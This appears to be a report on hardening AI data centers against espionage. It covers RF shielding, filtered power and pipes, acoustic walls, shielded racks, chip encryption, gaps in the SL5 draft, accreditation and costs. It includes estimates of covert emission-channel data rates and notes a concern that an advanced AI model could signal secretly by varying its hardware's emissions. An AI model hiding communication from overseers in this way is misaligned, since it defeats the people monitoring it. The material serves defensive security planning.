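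A SCIF's foil-lined wall is a much weaker barrier to radio signals than a full NSA enclosure, and builders often confuse the two. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the ICD 705 design puts foil between two layers of wallboard, and the screws for the second layer pierce it. Most pipes and cables also pass through the wall untreated. An NSA enclosure has shielding on all six sides, with special doors, filters and vents. The author works for ETS-Lindgren, which makes shielded enclosures, so he has an interest in the stricter standard, but his point about the screws is hard to dispute. An AI developer that asks only for "SCIF shielding" may not discover the difference until the walls are up, so it should specify how many decibels of shielding it needs and at which frequencies.

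### Power lines, pipes and ordinary wiring

A power filter lets mains current through and blocks signals at higher frequencies. The NSA requires filters to attenuate signals by 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz while reducing the mains voltage by no more than 2 percent. They must also run at full load for ten hours without their cases getting more than 25°C hotter than the room.

According to MIRI, commercial filters for TEMPEST use typically still pass some signals in the kilohertz range. If a hidden signal were as strong as the noise, 10 kHz of bandwidth could carry 10,000 bits per second on each cable, and the eight racks in MIRI's example have 64 cables. An ordinary filter also can't hide slow changes in the racks' power use, because it has to deliver that power. Thiergart and colleagues call for dedicated power conditioning to prevent analysis of these changes. Batteries could smooth out some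 of them, though a large training job would need a lot of batteries.

Metal pipes can carry signals much as wires do. Builders can connect each pipe electrically to the shield where it enters and replace a section outside the shield, usually at least 15 centimeters long, with plastic. But the water inside also conducts electricity and carries sound. MIRI suggests letting the water fall through open air into a tank and grounding it there. That may be practical for a few racks, but a large cooling system normally runs as a closed loop under pressure, and open tanks would need extra pumps and filters.

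Engineers also separate "red" wiring, which carries sensitive unencrypted data, from "black" wiring, which carries ordinary or encrypted data. When two cables run side by side, a signal in one can create a faint copy in the other, and a telephone or alarm cable could then carry that copy out of the building. The Department of Defense's *Red/Black Engineering-Installation Guidelines* are meant to reduce this kind of interception. Distance, metal conduits and separate power supplies help. The separation often fails years later, when an electrician puts a new cable in the nearest tray.

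### Sound walls and rooms within rooms

Soundproofing protects against a microphone in the next room, but not against one in the same room, which can pick up speech clearly and may transmit it by radio. Owners therefore need radio shielding as well as soundproofing in rooms where people discuss secrets.

Thiergart and colleagues want walls that meet Sound Group 3 or 4, the two strictest grades for SCIFs. Someone outside a Group 3 wall may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Ducts, door gaps and back-to-back power sockets can let sound through an otherwise good wall, so builders line the ducts, seal the door gaps and stagger the sockets.

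Ultrasound can also carry data. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel weakens airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB. Ultrasound travels much better through solid steel and concrete, so MIRI recommends air gaps between racks and vibration-absorbing mounts under them.

A room within a room combines several of these defenses. Builders put a complete metal room inside an ordinary one, on insulating mounts, with enough space around it for someone to inspect the outside. The NSA allows only one ground connection between the shield and the building. With that connection removed, the resistance between the shield and the building must be at least 10 million ohms. A forgotten pipe or hidden wire joining the shield to the building's steel would make the room fail this test. The test would not detect an optical fiber, which doesn't conduct electricity, so inspectors still have to look for fibers themselves.

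The drawback is that the gap takes up space. A gap 60 centimeters wide on every side of a 5-by-4-meter room occupies about 12 square meters, more than half the area of the room. People may also start storing boxes in the gap, which makes it harder to inspect.

### Shielded racks for AI chips

Standards for commercial data centers rarely recommend enough control of emissions, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The much stricter SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires companies to shield the facility and to put systems that process their most sensitive models in shielded racks providing 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, or an equivalent. The racks are a second layer in case the facility's shielding fails. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model could communicate secretly by varying the signals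 its own hardware gives off.

The NSA specification cited for the 100 dB figure gives that figure and frequency range for power filters, and refers to a separate curve for the enclosure itself. This matters because low-frequency magnetic fields pass through thin metal fairly easily. ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026) describes a shielded rack that provides 100 dB at 10 GHz but only 10 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz. Signals at such low frequencies carry little data. MIRI cites an experiment that sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage at 1.5 meters, which is far too slow for stealing model weights but enough for a cryptographic key.

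Other commercial racks offer less shielding at high frequencies. A 2026 model from ETS-Lindgren (2026) provides 80 dB at 5 GHz but only 60 dB at 10 GHz. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* guarantees at least 60 dB from 1 MHz to 1 GHz, with 100 dB available on request. These are the makers' own figures. Holland Shielding's *RF Shielded Racks* warns that laboratory results may not hold elsewhere and that every opening or cable is a leak.

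AI racks need many openings and cables. The ETS-Lindgren rack that reaches 100 dB has a 3.6-kilowatt supply (120 volts at 30 amperes). A rack of 72 AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would need about 108 kilowatts, 30 times as much. Removing that heat with air would take more than 5 cubic meters of air per second if the air warmed by 15°C, and all of it would have to pass through honeycomb panels. Water warming by 10°C could remove the same heat at about 2.6 liters per second, through two pipes. The shift toward liquid cooling therefore makes shielded racks more plausible, though wide pipes need metal inserts to block high frequencies, and some parts may still need air.

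A rack's shielding also stops working whenever technicians open the rack to replace a part. An owner could instead shield a group of racks together so that technicians can work inside with the door shut, but one device in the enclosure could then spy on the whole group.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need 100 dB of shielding or whether less would be enough. In the worked example, cutting the shielding from 100 to 60 dB raises the possible data rate 10,000-fold, so the answer depends partly on what surrounds the rack. A 60 dB rack inside a room that adds 40 dB might come close to 100 dB overall, provided the leaks don't line up and no cable bypasses both layers. For dense AI racks, that combination looks more practical than a perfectly shielded rack in an unshielded hall. Neither specification is enough by itself to protect encryption keys.

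### Shielding added later

Shielding a whole building is much easier during construction, when crews can lay a metal floor before anything stands on it and bring all the pipes and cables in through one panel. Later, they have to work around columns, racks and hundreds of existing openings. The Department of Defense's red/black guidelines, *MIL-HDBK-232A*, also list smaller measures, including enclosing individual equipment, using racks and cabinets, and putting equipment in screened rooms. An owner can probably add these to a finished building more easily than a shield around the whole structure.

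Reliable price comparisons are scarce. MIRI estimates that parts for its retrofitted design would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' value. The power filters would probably be the largest expense, while the steel for the enclosure would cost only a few hundred dollars before fabrication. MIRI designed the system for inspectors checking whether a data center obeys an international agreement, who can tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits per second. The estimate is also based on three weeks of research and assumes mass production, so an owner who wants 100 dB of shielding should expect to pay much more.

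Lost computing time could easily cost more than the parts. If the eight racks lose their value evenly over four years, each idle week costs about $150,000, as much as MIRI's highest estimate for the parts. An owner who is unsure whether they need shielding could build in the cheap preparations: a metal layer under the floor, space around the most sensitive racks, and a single entry point for cables and pipes. The doors, filters and shielded racks could come later.

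### Encryption inside the chips

If data stays encrypted until it is inside an AI chip, as Thiergart and colleagues want, the owner has much less need to trust the building. The protection works even in a rented hall whose construction nobody watched, and unlike a door seal, it doesn't wear out. If the only goal is to protect the weights, spending on better chips might well achieve more than spending on steel shielding.

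Today's chips offer only part of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. They want the AI chip to control its own memory, store its own keys, encrypt its links to other chips and refuse unsigned code. Even then, a compromised server might leak data by running approved operations in a harmful order. Chip designers must include these features before manufacturing starts, so a developer may need to negotiate for them years before it needs the building.

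Encryption also has limits that better chip design can reduce but not remove. A chip has to decrypt data to compute with it, so someone who opens the chip or measures its emissions may learn some of that data or the keys in use. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to detect tampering and, where appropriate, erase their secrets, but tamper sensors may not detect a nearby antenna. Shielding and guards therefore remain useful even around well-designed chips. Encryption doesn't prevent sabotage either, because an attacker can shut down a cooling pump without reading any data.

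Encryption is also limited because people can't read encrypted text or hold an encrypted conversation. A hidden camera can record whatever is on a researcher's screen. Thiergart and colleagues would ban windows, wireless devices, cameras, microphones and videoconferencing equipment from protected areas, except for windows that safety codes require. This would inconvenience staff, particularly those whose teams are split between cities.

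RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models. These sites would keep systems strictly separate and use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND concludes that they are feasible with proven technology, but that their fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most uses. These restrictions should also make the sites easier to shield, because fewer people and cables have to pass through the walls.

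A developer that can't afford to shield everything could rely mainly on encryption in its data halls and shield the small rooms where staff handle keys and discuss research. A 25-square-meter meeting room has 1/200 the floor area of a 5,000-square-meter hall, and its occupants give off about as much heat as a small electric heater.

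## What AI security standards ask of the building phase, and whether it is worth the cost

The main AI security texts cover finished facilities in far more detail than their construction. They specify how many trusted people must be present in a protected room and how quickly guards should respond to an alarm, but not who should watch the crew that pours the floor.

### What each text requires

RAND's 2024 report introduced the five security levels. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that houses the SL5 task force, reports on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that RAND mapped 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimated how feasible each was. Someone still has to translate the security levels into instructions for architects.

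Thiergart and colleagues have begun to do that for the top level. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Most of their draft adds to a NIST catalog of security controls. The catalog has no direct equivalent of their chapter on facility construction, so they based that chapter on the SCIF rules.

The NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson) covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. Because it uses "AI data center" as shorthand for the computing environment alone, a company could one day claim to follow NIST's AI data center guidelines without having done anything to secure the building.

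In their reports, IAPS and the Foundation for American Innovation argue for a standard but don't try to set one. IAPS drew on 21 experts and counts planning and construction decisions as part of data center security. The Foundation compared widely used standards with the needs of a site where one company trains frontier models, and found that the standards were designed for other settings.

The table leaves out the NIST draft because nearly every row is outside its scope.

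| | SCIF rules | SL5 draft | IAPS recommendations | Foundation for American Innovation recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Approved construction security plan before the contract | Layers of security considered in site choice and layout; no construction security plan | Security features from the outset | None on construction |
| Workers | Citizenship rules; observers and escorts where required | Vetting and escorts for protected areas; no scheme for building crews | None on builders | None on builders |
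| Materials | Tamper checks, random selection and secure transport, mainly abroad | Supplier reviews and component tests; no rules for ordinary building materials | Map Chinese-made components and replace them | Vet firmware providers |
| Inspection | During construction and before approval | X-ray, material and electrical tests of critical hardware; nothing on open walls | None on buildings | None on buildings |
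| Shielding | Where a specialist or official requires it | Required for protected areas, plus shielded racks | Research on chips that leak fewer signals | None, though it finds that most standards ask for too little |
| Accreditation | Government official | The company's own security chief or site security manager | A standard that governments can use in procurement | Additions to existing standards |

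### Where the SL5 draft stops short

Thiergart and colleagues adopt the SCIF rules for the finished building. Protected areas need walls, a floor and a ceiling that form a continuous barrier, with alarms on every entrance. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if staff leave secrets out in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff lock them in approved containers. But Thiergart and colleagues leave out most of the oversight that would show how the builders made that barrier and what they put inside it.

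The government rules that AI security standards cite start much earlier in a project. Under *ICS 705-1*, the standard on physical and technical security for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), security begins with planning and design, and all planning starts with an accrediting official's sponsorship. The SL5 draft does not call for a construction security plan or surveillance technicians.

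A company could argue that the draft includes them indirectly, because it calls for an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. But the choice of subset depends on the threats the company has in mind, and a company worried only about its weights might decide that the rules on construction crews don't apply.

The escort rule comes closest to covering construction. It requires an escort in protected areas for anyone without the highest sensitivity level, which would include nearly every electrician. But the draft defines a protected area as one where staff may process or store protected information, and an empty building shell holds none. Developers could therefore claim to comply whether they apply the rule from the first utility trench or only from the day the servers arrive.

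The hardware rules are similarly open to interpretation. They call for inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, but a company that counts only AI chips and servers as critical would not X-ray a cooling controller.

Some of the draft's sources are also out of date. The draft cites the March 2020 edition of the Tech Spec, although a newer one appeared in July 2021, and doesn't cite the 2025 changes that Holland & Knight (2025) reported. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centers.

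These gaps would be easy to close in the text of the standard. The next version could require an approved construction security plan before a developer signs the building contract, specify who watches the construction crews, and treat a future protected area as protected from the time the first utility trench is dug. An update dated 4 June (SL5 Task Force, 2026) appears to have left the building requirements unchanged. The task force is working on another version and on implementation guidance, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS.

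### Who approves the building

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its building, in place of the government's accrediting official. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed it in June.

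Letting the site security manager approve the building is the weaker option, because the same person could then write the security plan, inspect the work and judge the result. A manager who missed a hidden conduit during an inspection would later decide whether the inspections had been good enough.

A government accreditation also leaves a fuller record. *ICS 705-2* requires the accrediting official or a deputy to inspect the SCIF and review documents on its design, construction and operation before issuing a letter of accreditation. The letter, a formal statement on behalf of the agency's head, certifies how the agency designed, built and inspected the SCIF. It also lists each approved waiver and the date by which the SCIF should meet the waived standard.

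Government accreditation isn't fully independent either, since an agency's own official may accredit rooms that the agency is waiting to use. But other agencies may later put their own secrets in those rooms, so they have a reason to object to careless work. At an AI company, the security chief may report to an executive who has promised customers an opening date, and no outsider has to rely on the certificate.

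A certificate is weak evidence that a building meets the standard if most substandard buildings also get one. Suppose half of all buildings meet the standard, and company officers and outside inspectors both pass 95 percent of those. If a company's own officer also passes 80 percent of the substandard buildings, a certified building has only a 54 percent chance of meeting the standard. If an outside inspector passes just 20 percent of them, the chance rises to 83 percent. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an insurer might ignore a certificate that a company gives itself.

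Self-certification is still better than no decision. A named officer has to sign, which gives them a reason to ask for the records, and investigators can use these later if someone finds a surveillance device.

An outside accreditor could be private or public. On assessments of AI developers in general, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Accrediting buildings would be more work, since there are more buildings than developers, but the government already employs people who accredit SCIFs.

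Private engineers could do the routine inspections while a government official reviewed their records and had a few walls opened. Whoever does the inspections, the accreditor should start work before construction begins.

### US government steps since July 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST to help develop new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. IAPS had recommended a similar effort that would start with current best practice and work up to protection against the most capable states.

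The NIST draft followed a year later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes it as a response to the plan. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but agencies have written earlier NIST publications into contracts, and Wiley Rein expects that they may eventually do the same with this one. The firm sells help with NIST comments, so it has an interest in making the draft sound important.

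NIST had yet to release the part that would cover buildings when it published the draft. NIST has also organized an event with the Defense Department's supercomputing program, with current and upcoming AI data center standards on the agenda.

Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Such a framework affects a developer mainly through its defense contracts, so a company that sells only to the public could ignore it.

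In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centers. Such sites already have guards and controlled land, which would give a developer some security in depth from the first day of construction. Commercial crews would probably still do most of the building.

The government also wants these facilities built quickly. On the day it released the Action Plan, the White House ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. The same order revoked a January 2025 order that would have attached security conditions to AI data centers on federal land.

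Some researchers want the government to do much more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program with facility security as one of its five parts. The program would give the government and American companies the option of reaching SL5 if that became strategically important.

### What developers have published

The best-known public commitments from AI developers concern how they run a site. In 2024 OpenAI proposed round-the-clock monitoring of AI data centers, bans on carrying data-storage devices in or out, and two-person rules. It listed supply-chain verification as a subject for research. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter safeguards, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. A developer can apply these controls as a tenant in a building that someone else built, but they don't help it find surveillance devices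 hidden in the walls during construction.

Staff from several developers contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. They add that these people don't necessarily endorse the document, so the list suggests interest but doesn't show that any company has made a commitment.

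Developers have also argued publicly for faster construction. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the US AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. It presents regulation, supply chains, finance and labor as obstacles to overcome, and calls building AI in the United States a national security imperative. Watching and vetting crews would require more labor, and a company that considers speed important to national security will be reluctant to accept measures that delay construction.

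### Why some want security built in now

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that security "can't be bolted on later" because infrastructure takes years to deliver and nobody can redesign chips quickly. According to the report, a country that waits may end up relying on compromised hardware in the last stage of an AI race. The report also acknowledges that the spending is hard to justify until people take the military importance of advanced AI seriously.

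The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. An electrical transformer alone takes one to two years to arrive, as *Establishing Special Compute Zones* reports, and SCIF accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months. A developer that doesn't already have a suitable building when it makes the decision therefore can't meet the deadline, however much it spends.

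The timeline is another reason to start early. In May 2025, one of the task force's leaders aimed to make SL5 available to American developers within three years, according to the talk transcript *Security* (2025). The draft has since given the target as 2028 or 2029. A campus that breaks ground at the end of 2026 and takes two years to build would open at about that time, so its designers are making the relevant decisions now.

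Gladstone AI's claim is still too broad, since an owner can add door readers, network encryption and even shielded racks to a finished hall. It holds best for oversight of the builders, because nobody can watch their work after it is done.

Long equipment delays may make early security cheaper. If a site has to wait 18 months for a transformer, the owner can use that time to write the construction security plan and vet firms without delaying the opening.

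### Why others put networks and speed first

The evidence for network attacks is much stronger than the evidence for bugs in data centers. IAPS reports that Chinese state hackers have broken into critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or years. OpenAI's 2023 breach shows that intruders already target AI companies. Most of the well-documented cases of bugged buildings and typewriters involve embassies.

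The Foundation for American Innovation's near-term advice fits this record. It recommends that developers protect checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), isolate the networks that control the machines, and plan how to respond if someone steals or alters a model. Developers could start on all of this now in an existing hall. The Foundation does not argue against securing construction.

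Insiders are another reason to spend elsewhere. An employee with lawful access to the weights can steal them without a listening device, and secure construction won't prevent it. IAPS notes that foreign states often breach even high-security government systems, so a SCIF-grade building doesn't guarantee security either.

However, even if network and staff security matter more and get most of the budget, it would make sense to pay for the construction measures first, because a developer can fix a badly configured network two years after opening.

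### What it would cost

Delay could cost an AI developer far more than guards would. If a campus costs $40 billion, including $25 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over four years, each month the chips sit idle costs about $520 million.

The plan described earlier for watching four important rooms takes 480 watcher-days, which would cost $480,000 at $1,000 a day. Watching all 6,000 workers at the Soviet ratio would cost about $900 million, as much as leaving the chips idle for seven and a half weeks. An owner should therefore fit security work into the existing schedule wherever possible and have the chips delivered only after the inspections.

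The supply of trained observers would run out before the money did. If the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic expects were built as 50 campuses with 6,000 construction workers each, watching everyone would take 90,000 trained observers at once. Watching only four rooms on each campus would take 24,000 observer-days, or 48 people working full time for two years. The work would come in bursts, so it would need more than 48 people, but the country could plausibly train a few hundred.

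Most of the money for an AI campus goes to chips and electrical equipment, so Fisher's estimate that a SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space does not apply to the whole campus. If the walls, floors and doors made up $1 billion of the $40 billion and stricter rules tripled their cost, the total would rise by 5 percent. Shielding, filters and special racks would add more, and the delay might cost more than any of them.

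Whether these measures are worth their cost depends on the loss they might prevent. If that loss is $1 billion, watching the four rooms breaks even if it lowers the chance of the loss by about 0.05 percentage points. Watching the entire campus would have to lower that chance by 90 percentage points to break even, which is impossible if the risk starts at only a few percent.

A government might reach a different answer from a company. IAPS expects developers to underinvest because they don't bear all the losses from a theft, which include harm to national security and to competitors. If the total loss were $100 billion, watching the whole campus would break even if it cut the chance of theft by 0.9 percentage points. A company that would bear only $1 billion of that loss would still not pay for it. This is a good argument for public money or binding rules, but only if theft of the model could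 do that much damage.

### Building a small part to the highest standard

A developer could limit the cost by building only part of a campus to the highest standard. Thiergart and colleagues already divide facilities into zones:

- Black Zones have no network path to protected information and could be fairly ordinary buildings.
- Red Zones follow the SCIF rules and contain everything connected to the protected network, including remote offices.
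- Weight enclaves are the parts of the protected network where systems use the most sensitive models' weights directly. These systems also need shielded racks.

An enclave for running a finished model could be quite small. A terabyte of weights fits in the combined memory of eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, with room to spare. An enclave of 100 racks with 72 chips each could run many copies of the model. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would use about 11 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the power of a 300-megawatt campus.

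Training is much harder to confine. The weights are spread or copied across all the chips in the training cluster, so under the draft the whole cluster belongs in an enclave. If a training run used most of a campus's 200,000 chips, the enclave would cover most of the campus instead of a small part of it.

Each enclave must also fit in a single facility, and transfers too large for its outgoing data limit have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible, though they speculate that couriers could carry each day's updates between sites. A developer that expects to train on several campuses needs to decide whether it can do so under these rules before it buys land, because otherwise it will need one site with enough power for the whole run.

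RAND proposes purpose-built sites that avoid the training problem because they only run finished models. It intends them to reach SL5, but no one can confirm that they do until one has been built and tested. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed design and prototyping to begin.

The SL5 draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A room costs less than a building, but it shares walls, pipes and probably a cooling plant with the hall next door. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't settled how to separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. If cooling is shared, someone could shut it off from an ordinary part of the campus and stop the enclave without entering it.

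A separate building can have its own gate, contractor and cooling, so a small vetted crew can build it while thousands of other people work on the rest of the campus. If its inspection takes three extra weeks, the other halls can still open on time.

The separate building protects only what happens inside it. If a developer trains a model in an ordinary hall and then moves it to the secure building, an intruder in the training hall could copy the weights before the move.
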